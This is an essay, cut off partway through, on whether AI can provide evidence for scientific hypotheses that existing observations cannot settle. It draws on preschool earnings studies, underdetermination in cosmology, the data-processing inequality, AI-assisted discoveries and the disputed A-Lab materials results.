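# Whether AI can supply evidence for hypotheses that existing observations cannot settle

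## What does it mean for the evidence to be missing?

Researchers use artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse data, run experiments, build simulations and make forecasts. How much AI helps with an open question depends on why the question is open. Perhaps nobody has thought hard enough about the facts already on record, or perhaps the observation that would settle the question does not exist, because the outcome lies in the future, the records burned, or the experiment would be unethical. Philosophers of science have studied the second case for more than a century, mostly under the name of underdetermination, and probability theory can describe it with simple arithmetic.

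### A question about preschool

Does preschool raise what a person earns at age 40? The answer matters to California, which is in its second year of offering every 4-year-old a free year of school before kindergarten, called transitional kindergarten. The state budgeted about $4.1 billion for the programme in 2025–26 (Los Angeles Times, *Preschool, transitional kindergarten deliver big*, 2026). The evidence so far comes from a smaller version that began in 2012. Johnson and Land followed Californian pupils in state records from 2009 to 2019 (*Who Benefits from Public PreK Expansions & Increased K-5 Spending?*, 2026). In third and fourth grade, the first children to be reached by the smaller programme were nearly a full grade level ahead of comparable earlier children in reading, and about two-thirds of a grade level ahead in mathematics.

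These are observations of test scores. Nobody has observed the earnings, because children who were four in 2025 will turn 40 around 2061. The scores don't settle the question in the meantime either. Johnson and Land point out that the first gains from public preschool typically fade as children move through school, and that some studies of large programmes found no effect or a harmful one.

One older study did follow its children into adulthood. Between 1962 and 1967, David Weikart and his colleagues in Ypsilanti, Michigan, ran the Perry Preschool programme as a randomised trial, which assigns a treatment by chance so that later differences between the groups can be attributed to it. They gave preschool to 58 of 123 poor African-American children and none to the other 65. Schweinhart reports in *The High/Scope Perry Preschool Study Through Age 40* that median annual earnings at age 40 were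 $20,800 in the preschool group and $15,300 in the other.

Critics doubted the result because the sample was small, the study measured so many outcomes that some would look impressive by luck, and the staff had altered the random assignment. After a coin toss had decided which group would attend preschool, the staff moved five children of working mothers out of that group because home visits and transport were difficult for their families. Heckman, Moon and colleagues (2010), in *Analyzing social experiments as implemented*, addressed all three criticisms using the data already in hand. They replaced the usual tests, which rely on large samples, with tests that reshuffle the children between groups to estimate how often chance alone would produce so large a gap. They also required stronger evidence for each effect to allow for the number of outcomes, and corrected for the imbalances the staff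 had introduced. Important effects survived for both sexes. Correcting for the imbalances strengthened the case, because children of working mothers had started with higher test scores and moving them into the comparison group had made preschool look less useful than it was.

All of that thinking settled a good deal without a single new interview, but it cannot settle whether the results apply elsewhere. Arnold Ventures (2021), a philanthropy that reviews trials of social programmes, judged Perry a reasonably well-designed study but cautioned that researchers had been closely involved in running it, and that nobody knows whether the results would hold on a broader scale in typical classrooms. Schweinhart would extend the findings to any reasonably similar programme, with certified teachers, at most eight children per teacher and regular contact with parents. That rule is sensible, but data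 on 123 people from one Michigan town do not establish whether an ordinary Californian classroom in 2026 is similar enough to have the same effect on earnings.

### Hypotheses, evidence and likelihood ratios

A hypothesis is a claim about the world that could be true or false, whether or not anyone can yet check it. "California's programme raises earnings at age 40" is a hypothesis today, although the deciding observation is 35 years off. Evidence is an observation that is more probable if a hypothesis is true than if its rival is true, or the reverse. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is: it is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, then takes one multiplication:

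odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks the programme is as likely to raise earnings as to leave them unchanged, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. A follow-up at age 27 then finds former pupils ahead in earnings. If a lead of that size has a probability of 0.8 when the programme works and 0.2 when it does not, the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds become 4 to 1, which is an 80% probability that the programme raises earnings. A second observation of equal strength, independent of the first, would raise the odds to 16 to 1.

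Now suppose the observation is that the children enjoyed themselves, and that this has a probability of 0.9 under either hypothesis. The ratio is 1, so the odds don't change. A thousand more reports of the same kind wouldn't change them either, because each one multiplies the odds by 1. We can therefore have a lot of data on a question and still lack evidence that favors either hypothesis.

The ratio also depends on knowledge from outside the observation. For example, how strongly a lead in third-grade reading supports a prediction of higher earnings at 40 depends on whether such leads last. If they nearly always vanish by adulthood, children will show them almost as often in programmes that do nothing for earnings as in programmes that raise earnings, and the ratio is close to 1. If the leads tend to last, the same test scores are much stronger evidence. Heckman and colleagues did this sort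 of work on Perry, correcting the weight that readers should give to the existing observations without adding new ones. Such corrections are limited by the information already in the data.

### Underdetermination

Underdetermination occurs when the available observations fit two or more rival hypotheses equally well, so that the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples.

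The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the problem its classic form early in the twentieth century. He argued that a hypothesis yields predictions only together with other assumptions, such as those about the instruments, so a failed prediction does not show whether the hypothesis or one of the other assumptions is wrong. Astronomers faced this problem twice with Newton's mechanics. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they kept the theory and rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to find Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they tried the same repair by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but Vulcan did not exist and the theory was wrong. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge. He pictured beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges, so when an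 observation conflicts with the web, there is much choice about which beliefs to change.

Preschool studies have the same problem. If Californian pupils earn no more at 40 than anyone else, the programme may have had no effect, poor schools afterwards may have erased its benefits, or the skills it taught may no longer raise wages.

How much missing evidence matters depends on how long it stays missing. The philosopher Larry Sklar used the word "transient" for cases in which rival theories make different predictions but happen to fit everything observed so far. *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology* (Ferreira, Wolf and Read, 2025) describes a clear example. In the early 1960s, astronomers had only a few numbers with which to choose between the Big Bang and the Steady State theory, which holds that the universe looks the same at all times. By the middle of the decade, they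 had counted distant radio sources, detected the faint radiation left over from a hot beginning, and measured abundant helium. All three findings agreed with the Big Bang and were grossly inconsistent with the Steady State theory. Radio astronomy had supplied much of the new evidence astronomers needed, and most working astronomers quickly dropped the Steady State theory.

Some philosophers hold that other cases are permanent. In *Permanent Underdetermination from Approximate Empirical Equivalence in Field Theory* (2016), Pitts considers pairs of physical theories, one in which a certain particle has no mass and one in which it has a very small mass. As that mass approaches zero, the two theories' predictions become arbitrarily close. Experiments can lower the upper limit on the mass, but if the true mass is zero, no experiment of finite precision can rule out every theory with a tiny one.

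Wolf and Read (2025), in *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology*, find the same pattern in current research on dark energy, the unknown component that drives the accelerating expansion of the universe. Observers can summarise its behaviour in two numbers, and quite different theories can match the same pair arbitrarily closely. In one of these theories the universe eventually collapses, while in another the acceleration fades without a collapse. A better search for hypotheses can also increase the number of rivals, as in a case Wolf and Read mention. A group used machine learning to search for workable models of inflation, the burst of expansion thought to have occurred in the very early universe, and found several largely unexplored ones whose predicted signals are too faint to detect.

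The strictest results are theorems. David Malament conjectured in 1977, and J. B. Manchak proved in 2009, that almost every spacetime allowed by general relativity has a differently shaped counterpart that observers in the original could never rule out. Linford's *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe* (2026) explains that the proof joins infinitely many copies of the original spacetime through cuts placed where a given observer cannot see them. Everything any observer in the original could ever see then has an exact duplicate somewhere in the new spacetime. Linford uses a related theorem to argue that no amount of data could show that the whole of spacetime had a beginning. Many physicists would answer that a universe stitched together from copies is not a serious candidate. They may be right, but that judgment is part of the prior odds and does not come from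 any observation.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin objected in 1991 to drawing a general pessimistic conclusion from examples like these. They argued that the observations relevant to a theory can change, because new instruments widen what people can observe and every prediction depends on auxiliary knowledge, which also changes. A judgment that two theories are indistinguishable therefore applies only to what is known at the time, and later observations may separate them. They added that two theories with identical predictions can still differ in support, for instance when only one of them follows from a broader theory that has done well elsewhere. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, is more critical, and regards the claim that evidence always underdetermines theory as speculation based on an oversimplified account of inductive reasoning.

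The usual reply is that, although these verdicts hold only as of a given date, this doesn't help much. If some equally good rival exists at every date, the evidence still can't settle the choice for anyone who must decide now. The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks the history of science supports this, since evidence that seemed to favour one theory has repeatedly turned out to support a later one that nobody had imagined at the time.

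The dispute is unresolved for the most abstract physics, but Laudan and Leplin seem to have the stronger case on questions like the Californian one. No theorem prevents anyone from observing earnings in 2061. And if older studies established how reading scores at eight relate to wages at 40, the same scores that barely distinguish between the hypotheses today would begin to separate them. Even Wolf and Read allow that an unforeseen revolution in what cosmologists can observe might overturn their diagnosis. The reply still applies to the legislator, though, who has to vote on a budget this year.

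### Why an observation may be missing

"Missing" covers several situations, and they call for different remedies.

| Why it is missing | Example | Could waiting supply it? | Could money? | Could skill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome has not happened yet | Earnings in 2061 of Californians who were four in 2025 | Yes | It pays for the follow-up but cannot bring the date forward | No, though it may find earlier signs |
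| It belongs to a course of events that never occurred | What one Perry pupil would have earned without preschool | No | Not for one person; a trial can supply group averages | Not for one person; good comparisons can estimate averages |
| The event happens only once | How often a treaty without precedent would fail | It shows how this treaty fares, but gives no frequency | No | It can find looser parallels |
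| Its traces were destroyed | The burnt registers of a closed school | No | Only if copies or other traces survive | Only if copies or other traces survive |
| Producing it would be too dangerous or wrong | The effect of denying all schooling to children chosen by lot | Only if accident or law creates a similar case | No | In part, by finding such cases |

The preschool question falls under both of the first two rows. The earnings of today's pupils lie in the future, and no one will ever observe what they would have earned without the programme. Perry's second group made it possible to estimate average earnings without the programme, because chance had made that group broadly similar to the first. Where no such group exists, the data may only narrow the answer to a range, whose limits statisticians call bounds.

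"Yes" under waiting doesn't mean the evidence would arrive in time to be useful. Observations would eventually distinguish the two dark-energy theories, but on a timescale comparable to the life of the universe. A parent choosing a school and a state planning for 2061 would also have to wait. Only the state could plausibly wait long enough, and it would still get the answer long after making its decision.

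Skill matters most in the last two rows. California did not assign children to transitional kindergarten at random, but the law set a birthday cutoff of December 2, and children born just before and just after it differ in little else. Johnson and Land used that cutoff to estimate the effect of attending, though a cutoff gives information mainly about children born near it. Some traces of the past are destroyed, and philosophers disagree about how often enough survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some who think underdetermination is a lesser problem for sciences of the past, such as palaeontology, than for experimental sciences, and others who think it is a greater one.

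### What AI assistance covers

AI can help with a missing observation in five ways. It can analyse existing records, as Heckman and colleagues did by hand. It can choose experiments and run them, with laboratory robots or online. It can simulate how a modelled system would behave under stated assumptions. It can generate synthetic data, which come from a model instead of from measurement. And it can forecast, putting a probability on an outcome before anyone sees it. Experiments add measurements of the world directly. The other four methods start from what people have already recorded or assumed, and how much they can still change the odds that a hypothesis is true varies by case.

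Two kinds of limits apply to all five. One is the AI system's skill, since it may misread a codebook or miss a swap between treatment groups where a better system would not. The other is missing data, since even a better system or the best economists would have to wait until 2061 to observe that year's earnings.

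## How much more can AI learn from observations that already exist?

Reanalysis is usually cheaper than a new study, and Heckman and his colleagues showed with the Perry records how much it can recover. AI extends this work to collections too large for any team to read. AI helps most where existing material already determines the answer but nobody has extracted it.

### Answers already on record

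Mathematics is the clearest case, because axioms and definitions determine the answer to a mathematical question without any observation, even if nobody has worked it out. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers reported that year that AI systems had solved nine open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had stood for 56 years. Language models proposed the arguments, and Lean, a program that verifies proofs mechanically, checked them. In physics, by contrast, a theory can be perfectly consistent and still describe a universe other than ours, as a theoretical physicist argues in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026).

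The Herculaneum scrolls are closer to ordinary evidence. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 charred the scrolls in a Roman villa's library into lumps too brittle to unroll. X-ray scans from 2019 recorded the inside of some of them, but the ink barely showed because it was made of carbon, like the charred papyrus. In 2023, entrants in the Vesuvius Challenge, a prize competition, trained neural networks to recognise the faint texture that ink leaves on the surface. By early 2024, three students had recovered more than 2,000 Greek letters from one scroll, part of a philosophical work about pleasure. The scans had contained these letters for years, although the text had seemed to be destroyed, and researchers had lacked only a way to read them.

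Sometimes the relevant findings are published and readable, but nobody has connected them. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed that one group of medical articles described fish oil as thinning the blood and making platelets less sticky. Another group described patients with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers turn white and painful in the cold, as having thick blood and sticky platelets. The two groups of articles rarely cited each other. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help these patients, and a small controlled trial published in 1989 found that it delayed attacks in people with the primary form of the disease, but not in those whose symptoms came from another disease. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) credits Swanson's work with pioneering the idea behind literature-based discovery, which is that recombining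 published findings can anticipate results that researchers later confirm.

Swanson did this largely by hand. Language models are trained on far more text than he could read, and the historian Mark Humphries recently used one for a similar task. Yale's Beinecke Library holds an unsigned sketchbook from 1808 that shows a journey from Montreal to Fort William, a route too common to identify the traveller. According to IO+, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra named a French aristocrat, Rohan-Chabot, as the most likely author and found a travel journal of his, which a 2014 dissertation had cited. Humphries then compared the journal with the sketchbook, and the handwriting and descriptions of the journey matched. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also named Rohan-Chabot but did not find the journal.

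When the search ended, Humphries' attribution was more secure than Swanson's link because Humphries could check it against existing documents. The articles Swanson had connected gave him good reason to run a trial, but they could not show that patients would improve.

### What analysis cannot add

Information theory has a theorem about how much any analysis can extract. Let H stand for which hypothesis is true and D for the recorded data. Let T be any procedure that someone applies to the data, from taking an average to running the largest AI model, so that T(D) is the output. The mutual information I(H;D) is the average number of bits by which seeing D reduces uncertainty about H, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The data-processing inequality states that

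I(H;T(D)) ≤ I(H;D)

The output of an analysis cannot contain more information about the hypothesis H than its input data does. This holds even if the analysis involves random choices, provided they depend on H only through the data.

The reason is clearest when two hypotheses assign the same probability to every possible set of records. The probability of a given output is the sum of the probabilities of every set of records that would produce it. That sum is the same under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio of the output is 1. A cleverer procedure would group the sets of records differently, but the ratio would still be 1.

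In the earlier preschool example, the prior odds are even, and the probability of a lead in earnings at age 27 is 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. Settling the question takes one bit of information, and learning whether there is a lead provides 0.28 bits on average. An AI that summarises the follow-up without error passes on all 0.28 bits. If it reports the wrong result a tenth of the time, it passes on 0.17 bits, and the likelihood ratio of its answer falls from 4 to about 2.8. Better AI can raise this to 0.28 bits but no higher. Reports that the children enjoyed themselves provide 0 bits, however well anyone analyses them.

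### What computation can still teach

The theorem describes an ideal reasoner who has already worked out everything the data imply, which real reasoners have not. The statistician I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thought or calculation, without any new observation. Chess was one of his examples. Both players see the whole board and know the rules, so in principle the result of perfect play follows from the position. But a player may rate White's chances at 50%, analyse for an hour, and then rate them at 90%.

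The same thing happens in empirical science. Astronomers had known for decades about an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds per century. In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity produces exactly this drift, with nothing adjusted to make it fit. The observations had always been more probable under general relativity than under Newton's theory without a hidden planet, but nobody could have known that until someone had written down the theory and done the calculation. Science 2.0 points out that physicists still wanted a prediction made before the observation, and that the 1919 eclipse confirmed one when starlight bent near the Sun as the theory required. AI could do many calculations like Einstein's, checking old records against theories whose consequences nobody has had time to derive.

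An AI also brings something its user lacks, namely its training data. If K stands for that material, then the total information available is

I(H;D,K) = I(H;D) + I(H;K|D)

The last term is what K adds for someone who already has D, and it is never negative. A school official may learn much more about adult earnings from a model trained on decades of research into whether early leads in reading last than from the official's own table of test scores. That does not violate the inequality, because the model also draws on other people's observations. Simulations raise the same question of whether such an answer should count as evidence. But the answer adds nothing to the public record, and for the Californian question both D and K end 35 years too early.

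### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, boldly suggested in a 2008 story, *That Alien Message*, that an ideal reasoner could learn a great deal from very little data. In the story, the average person is about as clever as today's brightest students, and stars begin to flicker in a pattern aimed at Earth. The pattern encodes a picture of about 4.2 million bits, and further pictures follow every ten years. By the third picture, physicists have worked out much of the physics of the universe the pictures came from. To avoid fooling themselves, they show new students only the first 32 rows of a picture and test whether their theories predict the other 224.

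Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence attached to a webcam would be directly considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with, but he thinks these limits lie far above anything people have achieved. He is surely right about the raw quantity of information, since thirty bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a billion.

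The main published reply, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, argues that those frames contain information about the wrong things. The video shows that apples accelerate downwards but not that masses attract each other, and many other laws would produce the same frames. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might push or pull on everything equally, or objects might simply speed up until something stops them. Two apples falling side by side seem to count against Newton's law, because they don't visibly move towards each other. The attraction between them is about two trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze exerts roughly ten billion times as much force. To explain the fall by gravity, the reasoner would have to suppose an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between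 metal balls in the eighteenth century, but only with apparatus built to shut out other forces.

titotal also reveals that the apple and the blade of grass illustrating the post were computer-generated, by software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A reasoner who confidently derived general relativity from them would have been wrong.

Part of the disagreement is about what Yudkowsky claimed. titotal takes him to mean that the superintelligence would give these theories a high probability, but admits that other readings are possible. The weaker claim that a powerful mind would think of general relativity is plausible, because mathematicians had invented the necessary geometry before physics had a use for it. The frames would still give the theory almost no support over its rivals. Defenders can answer that quantum field theory leaves few options for how gravity could work,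 so a reasoner might favour Einstein's theory on general grounds. But people learned quantum field theory from a century of experiments that aren't in the video either. titotal has the better argument about evidence, and the obstacle would remain for any intelligence.

### Models trained only on the past

Researchers have begun to run a less extreme test, in which they train a language model only on text from before a certain year and check whether it can find what scientists discovered later. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, suggested a cutoff of 1911 to see whether a model could come up with general relativity. The model has to be trained from scratch because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, telling a modern model to act as if it knew nothing after a given date does not reliably remove its later knowledge.

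Most attempts so far have failed. The Chinese science reporter 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it puzzling phenomena that people could already observe then, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon, but it did not develop this further. Usually it imitated the phrasing of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

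*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English text from before 1931. The researchers propose rediscovery as a future test and do not report that the model has passed it. They did test whether the model could learn to program from a few examples, although its training text predates digital computers. It solved some problems, but all its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, it changed a plus to a minus to turn a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it.

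These experiments don't yet show much about what the best AI can do. The models are tiny by current standards, and scanning errors in old books make the text much harder to learn from. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on uncorrected machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Misdated documents and modern introductions also leak later facts into the training text. The 13-billion-parameter model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, so even a success would need careful checking.

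Another approach is to replace the names in historical cases with neutral labels. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to identify which of two rival accounts was a reinterpretation of the existing findings, for example Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's theory of the aether. It chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials with the real names and in 48% with neutral labels, about the 50% expected from guessing. The paper concludes that the model behaved as if it was recalling the answers. Recall may not fully explain the drop, since accuracy also fell from 83% to 25% on two episodes that the researchers had constructed. Either way, a model's success on a famous case is weak evidence that it could have judged the case at the time.

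*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests avoiding history by giving AI artificial worlds with hidden laws. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues have tried something similar. They gave a model data on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's mechanics, to see whether it would find the law of gravity. 张 reports that the model learned something but produced a different, incorrect law for each system. Unlike the case of the apple, this failure reflects the AI's ability, because the data contained a single simple law and the model missed it.

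### A new enzyme system with no known function

Current models do much better at searching a huge archive for something unusual. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic's researchers had asked Claude to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours and went through more than 200,000 of these enzymes, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*. They picked out 3,500 and narrowed those down to 20, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic estimates that such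 an analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

Earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, so the new part was the pattern beside it. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that he had shared some of his unpublished research with Claude and that the research contained essentially the same finding. Anthropic said it does not train Claude on user transcripts.

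As of early October, nobody knew what the system does. Its resemblance to CRISPR makes gene editing a reasonable guess, but Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results did not demonstrate editing or explain the mechanism. The search found a candidate in sequences that were already in databases, and biologists now have to test it in the laboratory.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this pattern of promising but unconfirmed candidates. Suppose each statement that a model's training data make plausible without settling has a probability between α and β of being true, given everything in the data. Then the ratio of true to false statements that the model proposes from this group can be expected to lie between α/(1−α) and β/(1−β), whatever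 the learning method. If the probabilities range from 10% to 20%, for instance, the model can be expected to make between four and nine false proposals for each true one. A model could avoid these errors by proposing safer statements, but these would mostly be minor extensions of what people already know.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also tested what makes discoveries more frequent. They trained models on materials science and gene regulation, and counted an output as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result that appeared after their training data ended. The models made more discoveries when a larger share of the facts in the training data occurred exactly once. The theory builds on another of Good's ideas, published in 1953. If many of the items in a sample have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all.

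Existing data can lead to new statements, some of them true, but in most fields someone still has to find out which ones are. Mathematics is different because a proof checker can verify whether a proof is valid without any observations.

### Does AI narrow the field of rivals or widen it?

A likelihood ratio compares only hypotheses that someone has thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls the rest "unconceived alternatives". One of his examples is Darwin's theory of heredity, in which every part of a parent's body sends out particles that build the same part in the child. On Stanford's account, Darwin never properly considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. The evidence Darwin had collected also fitted that idea.

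Odds of 4 to 1 give the favoured hypothesis a probability of 80% if there are only two candidates. If we reserve 30% for theories nobody has formulated, that probability falls to 56%. The 30% can't be much better than a guess, because nobody can calculate how well an unknown theory would fit the data.

AI might reduce the problem by finding the missing theories, as machine learning did with models of cosmic inflation, though finding them at first makes the evidence look less decisive. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published a proposal for quantum gravity after extensive work with GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+, it recovers Einstein's equations at low energies and gives finite answers where such calculations usually produce infinities. Reactions were mixed, and the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that the AI had introduced. But even a flawless proposal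 would be another candidate that agrees with existing observations, alongside string theory and loop quantum gravity, and physicists lack the experiments to choose between them.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind doubts that language models can produce the most important kind of alternative. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) grants that a model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's starting assumptions, but argues that it could not have invented them, because so few data pointed to them. An AI that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had only the small drift in Mercury's orbit to work on. According to The Decoder's account of his argument, *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, such an AI would have done what astronomers did and proposed the planet Vulcan to explain it.

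Zahavy's argument is a conjecture about what these systems can ever do, and a recent result in mathematics makes it harder to accept in full. In May 2026 an AI refuted a conjecture that Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Mullainathan, who is otherwise sceptical, told *Nature* that this was a real conceptual advance, since the AI had introduced some new, small-scale abstractions instead of searching by brute force. He added that it had also combined ideas already in the literature.

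Failing to find a rival to a theory could itself support the theory. Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger make this case in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015), partly with string theory in mind. A search is more likely to fail if few good alternatives exist, and if few exist, the existing theory is more likely to be right. Under fairly weak assumptions, a failed search therefore raises the theory's probability, even without new data about its subject. But a search may also fail because the problem is hard or the searchers lack imagination.

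AI could strengthen this argument by searching more widely, but a million AI agents that all look in the same place would add hardly anything to one. Suppose that a search has a 95% chance of failing when there are few alternatives, and that human researchers have a 70% chance of failing when there are many. Their failure then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4 in favour of there being few. A more thorough search, with only a 20% chance of failing when there are many, would raise the ratio to nearly 5.

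Tests of whether AI models can propose a wide range of hypotheses have not been very encouraging. *HypoSpace* (2025) describes tests in which researchers could list every hypothesis compatible with the data, such as all the causal diagrams that would explain a set of observations. The models usually gave valid answers, but they repeated themselves and missed a larger share of the possibilities as the full list got longer. The ten models examined in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) often gave the same strategy for a proof when mathematicians accept several. Some of this may be due to prompting, since a model can sometimes give alternatives that it doesn't offer by default.

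In the largest study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses for research puzzles from recent preprints, without showing them the scientists' own hypotheses. They then invited the scientists to rate proposals based on their own papers, and 6,749 did so. Models that answer immediately produced very similar ideas, but models that reason at length first covered a wider range, which suggests that the narrowness is at least partly a feature of particular systems. The models named in the paper, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

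Scientists seldom proposed null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect or no difference, and every model proposed them even less often, another weakness that reasoning did not fix. Bao and colleagues suggest that this comes from the training data, because researchers tend to leave negative results unpublished. This matters because "no effect" is often the most important rival hypothesis. In California, that rival is that transitional kindergarten does not change adult earnings.

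Null findings may be getting rarer in the published record. Bao and colleagues examined nearly 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share whose abstracts reported at least one null finding had been rising, but it fell in both fields after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The timing alone does not prove that AI caused the decline. If it did, future models will learn from a literature with even fewer null findings, making it harder for them to tell from old studies which effects are real.

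## When can automated experiments produce the missing observations?

Biologists can find out what Claude's enzyme system does by putting it into living cells and observing the effects. This produces new data, so it isn't subject to the limits of reanalyzing existing data. Laboratories that combine robots with AI now run thousands of experiments, often overnight and unattended. Whether these experiments can settle an open question depends on whether the available measurements can distinguish between the rival answers, and on how long the effects take to appear.

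### How an automated laboratory works

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. Its work follows a loop, which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*:

1. Propose. The researchers name a target compound that calculations predict to be stable. A model trained on published syntheses looks for similar known materials and suggests up to five recipes, and a second model suggests a temperature.
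2. Choose. The lab tries those recipes first. If none of them turns more than half of the powder into the target, an algorithm picks another, favouring routes whose last reaction releases a lot of energy.
3. Run. Robotic arms mix the ingredients, load them into a furnace and take them out once they have cooled.
4. Measure. The lab grinds the product and exposes it to X-rays, which the crystals scatter into a pattern of peaks that depends on the arrangement of their atoms. Software compares the pattern with those of known and predicted compounds to estimate what the powder contains.
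5. Update. The lab adds the reactions it has observed to a database, and the results guide the next recipe.

In its best-known run, the A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, and 30% of them produced their target. If a recipe produces a set of intermediate compounds already in the lab's database, the lab doesn't need to test it at higher temperatures, because the rest of the route is known. This can rule out up to 80% of the possible recipes. The database also improved some results. One calcium iron phosphate formed poorly because its ingredients first turned into two compounds that had little energy left to release. The algorithm found a route through a different compound with almost ten times as much, and the yield rose by about 70%.

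An automated lab also records its failed experiments, which the published literature mostly leaves out. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which such records proved useful. Chemists trained a model on unpublished failed syntheses, and the model was then better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new vanadium selenites.

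### Choosing an experiment that separates the rivals

A laboratory that wants to learn as much as possible from its next experiment can use a rule from information theory. It scores each possible experiment e by its expected information gain:

expected information gain = H(θ) − E[H(θ|y,e)]

Here θ is the unknown answer, y is the result the experiment might give, and H now means uncertainty in bits, not a hypothesis. The first term is the current uncertainty about θ. The second is the uncertainty that would remain after the experiment, averaged over its possible results. The difference is mutual information, the same quantity that limits reanalysis, calculated here for data that don't exist yet.

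Suppose a chemist has made a compound containing two metals. One hypothesis is that the metals alternate in a fixed order, and the other is that they sit at random on the same positions. The two hypotheses are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit.

One option is X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter from electrons, so if the two metals have nearly the same number of electrons, both arrangements produce practically the same pattern. Every possible result leaves the odds at 1 to 1, and the expected gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Having a robot repeat the measurement ten thousand times would not help the chemist tell the arrangements apart.

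Neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei and can distinguish many metals that are hard to tell apart with X-rays. Suppose an extra peak appears in neutron diffraction with probability 0.9 if the metals alternate and 0.1 if they don't. Either result makes one hypothesis 90% probable, which reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits.

The rule can't account for explanations no one has thought of, though. If the true explanation isn't among the listed hypotheses, an experiment can score well and still lead researchers to the wrong answer.

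### What had the A-Lab made?

The A-Lab chose its recipes to increase yield, which makes sense if the aim is to produce a material. It relied on X-ray diffraction alone to identify what it had produced, and that led to a long dispute.

In November 2023 the team reported that the lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected within days and then joined Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton to check every product. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that none of the materials was new. About two-thirds were probably known compounds in which different metals share the same positions at random. Because random arrangements are hard to compute, the calculations behind the targets had assumed fixed ones, so known compounds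 were listed as undiscovered.

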